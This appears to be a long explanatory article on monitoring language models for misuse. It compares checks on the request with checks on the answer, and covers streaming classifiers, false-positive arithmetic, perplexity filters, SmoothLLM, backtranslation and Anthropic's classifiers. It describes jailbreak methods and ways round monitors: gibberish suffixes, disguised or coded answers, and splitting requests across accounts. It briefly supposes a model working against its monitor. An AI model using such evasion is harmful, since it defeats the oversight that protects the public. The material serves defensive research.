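# Detecting AI misuse from the model's answer rather than the user's request

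## How requests and answers are monitored for misuse

Misuse monitoring means checking what people ask an AI system, and what the system answers, for signs that someone is using it to do harm. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The harms range from harassment to help with biological weapons. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of current practice, lists monitoring as one of several safeguards, alongside filtering the training data, further training of the model, access controls, and evaluations before release.

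Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a determined user can often find a wording that gets the help anyway, so developers also put separate detectors around the model. These detectors can check the request, the answer, both together, or signals inside the model. A detector that checks only the request can miss a harmful answer to a harmless-looking request, or flag an alarming request that the model refused without revealing anything dangerous.

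### From request to delivery

Suppose a bakery runs an assistant on its website. The bakery has given the assistant its full honey cake recipe so it can answer customers' questions about allergies, but has told it to keep the recipe secret. A rival baker wants the recipe.

The customer's message first reaches an input-side monitor, a detector that checks the request before the model answers. It may check only the latest message or include earlier turns. If it flags the request, the system sends a stock refusal without running the model. Otherwise the message goes to the guarded model, the language model whose use the developer is monitoring, which may still refuse. If the model answers, an output-side monitor checks the answer without access to the request. An answer that passes goes to the customer and, if the bakery keeps logs, is stored so that people or slower programs can search it later.

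Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the live part of this path as a formula:

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

The expression reads from the inside out. P is the user's prompt. The inner Filter returns P unchanged if it finds nothing wrong, and otherwise returns either nothing or a fixed reply. LLM turns what it receives into an answer, and the outer Filter checks that answer in the same way. The outer Filter takes only the answer as its argument, so a filter built this way cannot use the request to work out what the answer means.

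Some systems depart from this form. An exchange classifier judges the request and answer together. Other monitors use the guarded model itself. Probes are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. In self-assessment, the system asks the model, right after it answers, whether the conversation was misuse.

The rival baker can ask for the recipe directly. She can also ask for it in other words, for instance by asking what goes into the cake, how much of each ingredient and in what order. Or she can ask for a disguised answer, one that contains the recipe but does not look like a recipe to anybody who has not read her message.

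The input-side monitor can easily catch the direct request, though the assistant would probably have refused it anyway. The reworded request is harder for that monitor to catch. A list of forbidden words would miss it, but a language model trained for the job might not. Rewording makes no difference to the output-side monitor, because the answer lists the same grams of flour and honey either way. The disguised answer looks harmless to the output-side monitor, but the request may give it away because it had to explain the disguise.

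Information can also leak without an attacker. For example, a customer with an allergy may ask about ingredients, and the assistant may list all of them with quantities. The request contains nothing to flag, so only a check on the answer could stop the leak.

Neither monitor can identify who is asking. The bakery's new apprentice is entitled to the recipe, but her messages may look exactly like the rival's. Developers deal with this outside the monitor. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, vets some organisations by hand and then exempts them from certain blocks.

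An output-side monitor can wait for the complete answer, which keeps the customer waiting, or it can be a streaming classifier, which gives a new score as each token or batch of tokens appears and can stop the answer midway. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a streaming classifier at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. At every token, it estimates whether the full answer will turn out harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate crosses a set level. The customer keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen. In one round of tests, an implementation error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer, which made one attack initially look like a complete success.

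### Blocking now or reviewing later

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, mentions several responses to a flag, including blocking or changing the answer, ending the session, sending the case to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, going to law enforcement. Much depends on whether the system acts before or after the user reads the answer.

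Real-time blocking has to be fast and use little compute, since it runs on all traffic while users wait. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 combine it with later review. Live classifiers scan inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of information, initially only about biological weapons. Separate "offline" monitors then check past traffic, within the limits set by retention and privacy rules. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the offline monitors can outperform the live ones because they are less constrained by delay and compute. However, they flag an answer only after the user has received it.

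For the bakery that may be too late, because a single leaked answer can give away the recipe. In Anthropic's account of the weapons threat, an attacker without expertise needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a flag that comes a day late can still interrupt the attack. Later review also lets the developer measure how often the live monitor misses misuse and how often it blocks harmless users, and find attacks to train against. Anthropic expects to make many such adjustments within one to ten days, and allows weeks to months for weaknesses that need a new kind of defence.

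All of this requires logs. The Frontier Model Forum calls them a cheap way to find patterns that real-time detection misses, but acknowledges that many users would prefer that companies not keep their conversations.

### Jailbreaks, thresholds and rates

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain, and Sharma and colleagues add that the answers must be highly detailed and specific. They worry most about universal jailbreaks because people without expertise cannot check what the model tells them and need help at nearly every step, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally, or yields only generalities, is of little use to them.

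Most monitors produce a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system flags the exchange. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless exchanges. The detection rate is the share of harmful attempts that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Judging a monitor requires both rates, since a monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but also flags every harmless exchange.

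Developers often decide how many refusals of harmless requests they will tolerate and accept the detection rate that results. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of an exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. At the same threshold, the rate on Anthropic's live traffic was 0.038%. A false-positive rate is therefore specific to the traffic on which it is measured.

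The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that yield a harmful answer, as judged by a stated grader. An attempt can fail because a monitor caught it, because the guarded model refused, or because the attack garbled the question so badly that the answer was useless, so the share of attempts that fail is not the same as the detection rate.

Experiments by Xin and colleagues show how far an attack's pass rate can exceed its success rate. The pass rate is the share of attempts that neither filter flags, while an attempt counts as successful only if it passes both filters and the answer is still harmful. In one test, with Meta's small open model Llama-2-7B behind OpenAI's moderation classifier, an automated attack had a pass rate of 41%. Yet only 25% of attempts produced a harmful answer even with no filters in place, so at least 16% passed both filters without producing one. The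 output filter flagged just 2% of attempts, which is poor even allowing for the three quarters of answers that contained nothing harmful.

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies with experiments of its own, argue that an attack success rate depends on the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of questions and the grader together. When they regraded identical answers, the measured success rate changed with the description of the harmful behaviour they gave the grader. Two papers that report a 30% success rate for the same attack may therefore have measured different things.

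### Why most flags are wrong

Misuse is rare, and this affects how well monitors work more than almost anything about their design. Suppose 20 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful. A monitor that detects 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones would catch 19 of the 20, but it would also flag about 500 harmless exchanges.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
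| Harmful | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 999,480 | 999,980 |
| Total | about 519 | about 999,481 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor raises about 519 flags and 19 of them are right, which is under 4%. In general, if π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are right (the precision) is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

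With π this small, improving d barely raises precision. Even if the monitor caught all 20 cases of misuse, only 20 of its 520 flags would be correct. Halving f helps more because it removes 250 wrong flags, which nearly doubles precision to about 7%.

Accuracy is a useless measure here because almost all exchanges are harmless. The monitor in the table gives the right verdict on 99.95% of exchanges, but a monitor that never flags anything gets 99.998%. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem at OpenAI in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. When they audited the people who labelled their training data, agreement between labellers and auditors could look arbitrarily high because almost every sample was harmless. They switched to a measure based on the suspicious samples.

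The 0.05% in the example matches a rate measured in practice. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment (the monitor scores real traffic but does not interfere), and it flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure includes both correct and incorrect flags, but if misuse is anywhere near as rare as in the example, nearly all of them are incorrect. The example's 20 harmful exchanges in a million is an assumption, and the real number depends heavily on the type of harm. Among prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% hateful threats, or 400 and 170 in a million. With 400 harmful exchanges in a million instead of 20, about 43% of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

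Whether 500 wrong flags are too many depends on what happens to flagged conversations. If the system declines to answer, one harmless user in 2,000 is wrongly refused, which most companies could accept. Closing 519 accounts to stop 19 people would be grossly unfair to the other 500. The flags are very useful for human review, though, because reviewers would read 519 conversations instead of a million.

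A developer can also automate the second reading. In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first monitor passed on about 55,000 of every million exchanges (5.5%), and the system as a whole flagged about 500.

A monitor's misses are not independent, because a universal jailbreak can get many harmful answers past it. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of escaping detection, an attacker who needed ten answers would get all ten past the monitor about once in ten trillion tries. An attacker with a universal jailbreak could succeed far more often, so a 95% detection rate averaged over many kinds of attack is a poor guide to how reliably the monitor would catch that attacker.

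### Where these monitors came from

The first detectors that developers put around language models came out of content moderation, the work of finding abusive posts on websites. The classifier that Markov and colleagues described in 2022 scores text in each of eight categories, such as violence, self-harm and hate, and treats text from users and models the same way. Training data was hard to collect because undesired text was rare. Only 3.4% of texts in random samples of OpenAI's traffic earned any undesired label, so the team used earlier versions of the classifier to select texts with high or uncertain scores. About 40% of the selected texts earned an undesired label.

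Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that judging a request and judging an answer are different tasks, because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it. Their team at Meta fine-tuned a single language model for both tasks and switched between them by changing the wording of the instruction. The model's first word is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word serves as the score. In their example, a user asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant gives an unsafe answer that suggests stealing one from a zoo.

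When Llama Guard judges an answer, its input also includes the user's message. Its answer check is therefore more like an exchange classifier than the outer Filter in the formula, although people often cite Llama Guard as the template for separate input and output checks.

The classifier scored 0.945 out of 1 on requests and 0.953 on answers, using a measure that combines precision and detection rate over all thresholds. These scores are high, but the labelled data behind them was 13,997 prompts with their responses, and roughly half of each were unsafe. Precision on such a set is a poor guide to precision on live traffic, where the unsafe share can be thousands of times smaller.

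### Where the positions part

Almost everyone who builds these systems accepts some version of the monitoring pipeline, but they disagree about which stage provides the best evidence of misuse. Checking the request comes first and can prevent a harmful answer from being written, but users can ask for the same harmful information in many ways, and the request may not contain enough evidence to catch them all. The answer seems more reliable to check because it must contain the information in some form to be useful, though users can ask the model to disguise it. It remains unclear how much usable detail survives the disguise and whether a monitor needs to see the request to recognize it.

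Signals from inside the guarded model might reveal what the text conceals. Their value is less clear if the attacker has used a prompt or training to make the model work against the monitor. An attacker may also split a harmful request into innocuous questions and ask them on different days from different accounts, so that no single request or answer is worth flagging. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that filtering text can never be enough. Others reply that the importance of each failure depends on whether attackers can actually cause it in a deployed system and how much work that takes.

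## The case for judging the request

A monitor that blocks a request stops the exchange before the model writes anything. If the bakery's input-side monitor catches the rival's message, the assistant never writes an answer that could leak the recipe, and nobody pays to generate one. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) describes a safety framework for small language models that skips all later stages once it rejects a request.

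With a streaming classifier, part of a harmful answer can reach the user before the classifier stops it. To estimate how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, cut each answer that only the output classifier had caught at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold, and had a language model judge what remained. In 117 cases (1.17% of attempts), the user would already have received harmful content. That is small but not negligible compared with the further 3.3% of attempts that the system failed to block at all.

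Timing matters more for agents, which are models that use tools to do things such as send emails or run code. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* that checking the response cannot prevent a tool action that has already run. Developers can partly address this by also checking each tool call. OpenAI's monitors against biological misuse scan tool calls as well as user messages and final outputs, according to *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that summarises current practice.

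Blocking requests before the model answers saves much compute only when a large share of the traffic is hostile. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) point out that when a guard waits for the answer, the model has to generate it in full, even if the guard then blocks it. But a monitor that flags 500 exchanges in a million saves at most 500 answers by blocking early, and it has to read a million requests to do so. Requests can also be long. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found an average of about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so their input classifier had roughly 32 times as much to read as their output classifier.

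The better argument is that the request contains evidence that the answer lacks. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a dataset for testing how models respond to intent, has sets of prompts that share a task and level of detail and differ only in how they frame the user's purpose. If a model gave the same answer to the benign and malicious versions, a monitor that checked only the answer could not tell them apart. The request may also reveal that an answer is disguised, as in the bakery example. In *GuardNet*, Forough, Maheri and Haddadi (2025) therefore argue for detecting hostile intent directly in the prompt "rather than relying on post hoc output filtering".

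### Looking for strange text

Some input-side defences ignore intent and look for the marks that an attack leaves on the text. Perplexity filtering is the simplest. Its main target is GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens which, added to the end of a harmful request, gets the model to comply. The string is usually gibberish, and a language model predicts gibberish badly. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, let a prompt of n tokens through only if

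−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) < T

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it, and T is the threshold. The left side is the logarithm of the perplexity. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20 and its logarithm is about 3.

Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short attack string. If a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens that average 3 on this scale and 20 gibberish tokens that average 8, the overall average is 3.5, which may well pass. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed version, which scores the prompt in chunks of ten tokens and flags it if any chunk is too improbable. In this example, a chunk inside the gibberish would score about 8.

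Without a filter, the original attack succeeded on up to 96% of attempts, depending on the model, but no more than 1% of its prompts passed either version of the filter. When the attacker also optimised for low perplexity, almost all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one.

But on average, the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues call dropping one harmless query in ten "untenable" and suggest passing suspicious prompts to other defences instead.

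The filters also do not detect harm. Jain and colleagues set T to the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of these requests pass by design and the guarded model has to refuse them itself. A jailbreak written in fluent English also passes.

### Altering the request

Erase-and-check looks for a harmful request that an attack has disguised. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) describe the simplest version in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. The system deletes up to d tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on the original and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system rejects the prompt.

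If the filter flags a harmful prompt P, the system is guaranteed to reject P with any string of up to d tokens added to the end, because one of the shortened versions is exactly P. With Meta's Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues could certify detection of 92% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. This figure is the filter's accuracy on the plain prompts, so they did not need to run any attacks to get it.

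The "92% certified" guarantee is narrower than it sounds, because it covers only extra text added to harmful requests that the filter already recognises. It does not cover the same request in different words, since deleting parts of the new wording does not restore the old one.

Protecting against more flexible attacks also takes much more computation. For a prompt of 100 tokens with d = 20, the filter has to check 21 versions if the added tokens are all at the end, and about 2,000 if they form one block anywhere in the prompt. If they can be scattered anywhere, there are more than 10²⁰ versions, too many for any filter to check. Kumar and colleagues offer faster variants without the guarantee, one of which caught over 90% of GCG attacks while checking 30% of the shortened versions.

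Every extra check is another chance to wrongly flag a safe prompt. With d set to 20, the Llama 2 version wrongly flagged 3% of safe prompts.

Perturb-and-vote relies on GCG's strings being fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing 10% of the characters in such a string could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. Their defence makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and has the guarded model answer all of them. A separate check decides which answers are harmful. The system then takes a majority vote and returns a random answer from the majority.

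To analyse this, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the string's characters change. Let α be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The defence then succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. This is the chance that at least half of the copies fail. With ten copies and α = 0.8, it is 99.4%. With α = 0.3, it is 15%, which is worse than sending a single altered copy. Voting amplifies whatever usually happens, so it helps only if the alterations break the attack more often than not.

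Changing a few letters in a fluent role-play request barely affects its meaning, so α can be very low. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the random typos with rewrites meant to preserve the meaning. The system can correct a request's spelling, put its verbs in the past tense, swap in synonyms, or translate, summarise, paraphrase or reformat it. It then votes over the answers as before.

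Different rewrites suit different attacks. Correcting the spelling destroys much of a GCG string but does little to a well-written story. A summary may strip out the fictional setting that made the model comply, but it can also drop details that an honest user needed. Ji and colleagues therefore train a small network to choose the rewrites for each prompt, and reward it when the model refuses attacks and answers harmless questions correctly. But a faithful paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six input-side defences against fluent jailbreaks and found that none gave consistent protection.

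These voting methods are odd examples of judging the request because they lose most of that approach's advantages. They alter the request but vote on the answers, and the system has to generate several answers to every prompt, including harmless ones.

### Trained prompt classifiers

Developers can instead train a classifier on examples of harmful and harmless requests. It processes each request once and can learn to recognise meaning as well as odd spelling. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a recent open-weight example, gives a verdict and a score for each category of harm. It leaves the response to the application, which could block the request, reply with a clarifying question, or send the request to a larger model or a human reviewer.

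GuardNet uses one classifier to decide whether the whole prompt is an attack. If it is, a second classifier marks the offending tokens so that the system can remove them and forward the rest. On jailbreaks from LLM-Fuzzer, a tool that mutates known attacks, Forough and colleagues report an F₁ score (a combination of precision and detection rate) of 99.8%, up from 66.4% for earlier defences. The score may be this high partly because LLM-Fuzzer's prompts are easy to recognise.

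Other results are less favorable to judging the request alone. Cai and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2, given only the prompt, detected 71.6% of the jailbreaks that an attack called AutoDAN had produced against a Llama 3 model. To catch more, they have much smaller models draft answers to the request, then give a guard both the request and the drafts. Jailbreaks written for large models often work on small ones, so a harmful draft is a warning sign.

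The drafts reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with checking the prompt alone, though the improvement varied greatly between attacks and models. The system reached its verdict in about 3% of the time that a guard needed if it waited for the large model's answer. This is a clever way to keep the speed of an input check, but it still relies on having an answer to examine, which suggests that the prompt alone was not enough.

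### How Anthropic trained its input classifier

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a language model as a classifier to judge requests. Its training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry.

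A model trained to help with anything writes requests in each category, and another model filters out refusals. The developers then create more examples by translating the originals, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. For the version they tested in a bug bounty, they also had a model generate new attacks. They left those examples out of a later chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless ones were too close to the forbidden categories and made the training data less clear.

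When Sharma and colleagues removed the harmless examples generated from the permitted list, but kept a general pool of harmless text, robustness dropped sharply. They argue that the classifier needs harmless examples near the boundary to learn where it is. Without them, developers have to set a more lenient threshold to avoid refusing honest users, and more attacks get through.

The input classifier also learns to block requests that try to set up coded communication, or to disguise the answer so that nobody can understand it without the request. The output classifier can miss these answers because it doesn't receive the request.

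For the chemical-weapons version, the developers put each conversation inside a fixed set of instructions that ends with an unfinished sentence, and the classifier predicts whether it continues with a verdict of harmful or not harmful. The instructions tell the classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or new language, even if the hidden message is harmless. A teacher making a cipher puzzle for a class could therefore be blocked. The developers accept this risk because the classifier cannot check every hidden message.

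### How much the input classifier contributed

Sharma and colleagues tested the parts of their bug-bounty system on a random 10% of the prompts that the red-teamers (people paid to attack the system) sent. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's answer to the original question.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
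| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that still worked after safety training. This is strong evidence that checking requests can stop real attacks by motivated people. However, the comparison didn't test an output classifier alone, so it can't show whether checking requests works better than checking answers. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the successful attacks that reached it, but those were the ones the input classifier had missed. It might have done better or worse on the full set.

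The 16% in the first row is surprisingly low, since a model with no safety training should answer nearly everything. Sharma and colleagues think the red-teamers probably changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. If the rival baker asks so vaguely that the monitor does not flag her request, she may get a good answer about cakes in general, but the grader marks the attempt as a failure because the answer lacks the honey cake recipe. Most of these prompts would therefore have failed even without a classifier.

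The 2% also came from a bug-bounty system that, as a whole, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved pair of classifiers had an even lower attack success rate on the same sample and a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. However, its test was easier because the red-teamers had never attacked that version directly.

### One request, two purposes

Even a perfect reader of requests would sometimes be unable to tell whether a request is malicious. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks for code to get back into their own account, when the same code could also break into somebody else's. The paper's grading scheme has a separate level for such requests, between definitely benign and definitely malicious. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) makes the strongest version of this objection, which is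 that if an honest user and a malicious user send identical text, the text cannot show which user is which.

People do not agree on how to handle these requests either. In the same paper's user study, 34.7% of answers leaned towards refusing an ambiguous request related to cyber attacks, and 42.1% were neutral or unsure. For a request related to fraud, only 13.7% leaned towards refusal. A filter that checked only the query blocked many of the paper's ambiguous requests, but without a measured false-positive rate, it is unclear how many honest users it would also have blocked.

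Experts are especially likely to be flagged by mistake. The chemical-weapons classifiers of Sharma and colleagues wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that some of the mistakes come from limited ability in chemistry, but even a larger classifier cannot tell two identical requests apart.

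Like a monitor on the request, a monitor on the answer cannot determine the user's intent, but it may not need to. The guarded model can respond to an ambiguous request with a general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details, and the monitor can let that answer through, whereas blocking the request would prevent the model from answering at all.

Hu and colleagues compared filters on the input, on the response and on both, using 1,250 human-labelled conversations about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Filtering only the response gave users the most safe and relevant answers, partly because the model handled many alarming prompts safely by itself, but filtering both reduced users' exposure to harmful content more. The ordering was the same on a public set of 5,654 prompts with a different filter. These were single-turn chats, however. A company worried about weapons might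 also accept more refusals in exchange for fewer harmful answers.

Defenders of input checks reply that a monitor can also read the earlier conversation, as Anthropic's classifier does. A question about account recovery looks more suspicious after ten questions about a former partner's email. This context should help, although its benefit still needs testing, according to the paper on indistinguishable intent. Earlier messages are no use when an attacker starts a new conversation with an innocent-looking, well-written question.

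Vetting users, as Anthropic does for some organisations, addresses the identical-text problem more directly because it adds information that no message contains. But a customer with an allergy visiting the website for the first time has no history or credentials, so the monitor has only her question to assess.

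## The case for judging the answer

The main argument for judging the answer is that a useful answer has to contain particular information, while a request only has to get the model to comply, so an attacker can vary it almost without limit. A usable cake recipe, for example, has to give the ingredients, quantities and method, however the request was worded. A monitor that recognises such information can catch a harmful answer without recognising the trick that produced it.

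The attacker also has less control over the answer than over the request. She can keep rewriting the request until it passes, but the guarded model writes the answer. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason for checking answers. The attacker still has some control, because she can ask the model to disguise the answer or collect the harmful information in harmless-looking pieces.

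People also seem to agree more about answers than about requests. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, which describes a family of open monitors, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that public test sets are more consistent about which answers are unsafe than about which requests are. They suspect that some test sets allow borderline requests because the model may answer them safely, while others treat the same requests as ones to block before the model answers. People who label answers don't have to guess how the model will respond.

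Answers can still be harder than requests for a classifier to judge. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) compares a new monitor for answers with HaloGuard 1.0, the same team's monitor for requests. The answer monitor scored lower on all three public test sets that label both requests and answers, by 2.3 F₁ points on HarmBench, 4.4 on Aegis 2.0 and 24 on WildGuardTest, which includes many adversarial prompts. A jailbreak is often easy to spot, but it is harder to tell whether it got anything harmful out of the model, which is mostly what matters.

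### Defining harm and enforcing the definition

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) make the argument more formally in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They divide a defence into two stages. The developer first defines which answers are unsafe, then enforces the definition by training the model, screening requests or filtering answers.

A filter that blocks exactly the answers covered by the developer's definition of "unsafe" enforces that definition perfectly, whatever the request was. Its only errors are letting through unsafe answers that the definition misses and blocking safe answers that the definition wrongly includes. If this is right, defending a model reduces to recognising unsafe answers.

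To test whether the other kinds of enforcement could do as well, Kim and colleagues defined an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "purple", so that there could be no dispute about which answers were unsafe. They trained three open models, each with about seven billion parameters, to avoid the word. With the better of two training methods, all three avoided it on every ordinary test question, including questions that were very likely to elicit it.

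GCG, the automated attack that adds strings of gibberish to a request, then reduced how often the models avoided the word to at most 3.5%. Further training on examples of the attack restored the rate to 100% against new strings of the same kind. But when Kim and colleagues ran the attack again on the retrained models, they avoided the word less than 9% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also tried three input-side defences: paraphrasing the request, filtering by perplexity, and showing the model examples of refusals. Against attacks designed with the defence in mind, the defended models avoided the word "purple" between 0% and 37.5% of the time, whereas a filter that searches the answer for the word would catch it every time.

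The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because harm here is defined as a string of letters, which a computer can match perfectly. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a trained model what colour red and blue make, and the model describes a colour "intermediate between the two". That answer passes the filter, but anyone who knows how colours mix can tell that it means purple.

Real definitions of harmful answers are much messier. When Kim and colleagues filtered answers with the classifier HarmBench uses to grade attacks, it rejected 64.3% of a Llama 2 model's answers to harmless reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD. They also assume that an answer is harmful or harmless regardless of the request, which is often false.

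Kim and colleagues make a related complaint about safety benchmarks. DecodingTrust, for example, measures toxicity with a public tool called Perspective API. Kim and colleagues used the same tool as a filter and cut the measured toxicity of five models from between 32% and 92% to zero. This doesn't show whether the tool recognises toxicity correctly, because any filter gets a perfect score if it is also the grader.

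The purple experiment is strong evidence against relying on trained refusals or request screening when the attacker knows the defence. It is much weaker evidence that filtering answers would work for weapons or fraud, where the hard part is defining which answers are harmful.

### Judging a finished answer

One early approach left the definition of "harmful" to a language model. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) gave each answer, without the request, to another copy of a model to classify as harmful or harmless. The paper tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as judges, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model.

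Both judges caught at least 96% of the harmful answers. GPT-3.5 flagged none of the harmless ones, but when the question about harm came before the text, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own harmless answers, including one about opening a spreadsheet. Moving the question to the end cut this to 9%, although Llama 2 still flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's harmless answers.

Phute and colleagues conclude that the method reduces attack success to "virtually 0", which is too generous. They hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2, and those are the easiest to catch. They also tested only 50 harmless answers, too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A judge that wrongly flags 6% of harmless answers would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 50, but would flag about 60,000 in a million harmless exchanges.

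Judging the answer held up in some harder tests. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) reports that ordinary language models used as judges remained robust to added attack strings that defeated Llama Guard, though it acknowledges that the judges can also be attacked.

Wang and colleagues proposed a check called backtranslation. If the guarded model answers a request, a second model infers the request from the answer alone, choosing the most harmful possibility if several are plausible. The system then sends the inferred request to the guarded model. If the guarded model refuses it, the system refuses the original request too. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer.

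Suppose the rival baker hides her request in a long story, and the assistant is fooled into listing the flour, honey and oven temperature. The second model reads only this list, not the story, and guesses that somebody asked for the honey cake recipe. The assistant is then given that plain request and refuses it because it has been told to keep the recipe secret, so the rival gets nothing.

A bad guess could block an innocent customer. To reduce this risk, the system measures how well the guessed request S′ explains the original answer O:

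(1/N) Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁), summed over the first N tokens

where P is the probability that the guarded model gives each token. If the average is −2 or lower, the system ignores the guess and delivers the answer.

The hardest test used PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a request based on how the defended system responds. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests on which each defence held.

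| Defence | Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 36% | 64% |
| SmoothLLM (random typos and a vote) | 2% | 28% | 82% |
| Paraphrasing the request | 4% | 64% | 54% |
| Model rates its own answer | 6% | 46% | 68% |
| Backtranslation | 56% | 76% | 94% |

Backtranslation won easily, but the grading was lenient. GPT-4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10, and the defence counted as successful unless the rating was 10. The comparison with self-rating is also less reliable for the two models other than GPT-3.5, because Wang and colleagues could not get self-rating to work reasonably on them without more tuning.

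The method inherits the guarded model's weaknesses, so guessing the request achieves nothing if the model would answer the plain request anyway. It also raised the average wait with Vicuna on ordinary questions from 42 to 87 seconds, or to 50 seconds if the system generated only the first 20 tokens of the second answer, which are usually enough to recognise a refusal.

### Scoring an answer as it appears

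Sharma and colleagues' streaming classifier is a language model with a small extra layer. At each token, this layer uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the full answer will be harmful.

The training examples have one label for the whole answer, y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. For an answer of T tokens, the training process minimises

λ · L_NTP + Σ [−y log pₜ − (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)], summed over t from 1 to T

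where pₜ is the classifier's prediction after token t. The sum penalises the classifier at every token for being far from the final label. The other term, L_NTP, is the usual loss for predicting the next token. Sharma and colleagues include it to regularise the training, and λ sets its weight.

The obvious choice for pₜ is the current score. But once the system has stopped an answer, a lower score later cannot restart it, so what matters in use is the highest score so far. Training on the highest score from the beginning can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects how the classifier's weights change. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two:

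pₜ = (1 − ω) · (current score) + ω · (highest score so far)

They start with ω at 0 and raise it steadily until it reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training.

Suppose a customer asks why the honey cake is so good, and the assistant writes "The secret is patience". If each word is one token, the scores might look like this:

| | The | secret | is | patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current score | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
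| Highest so far | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
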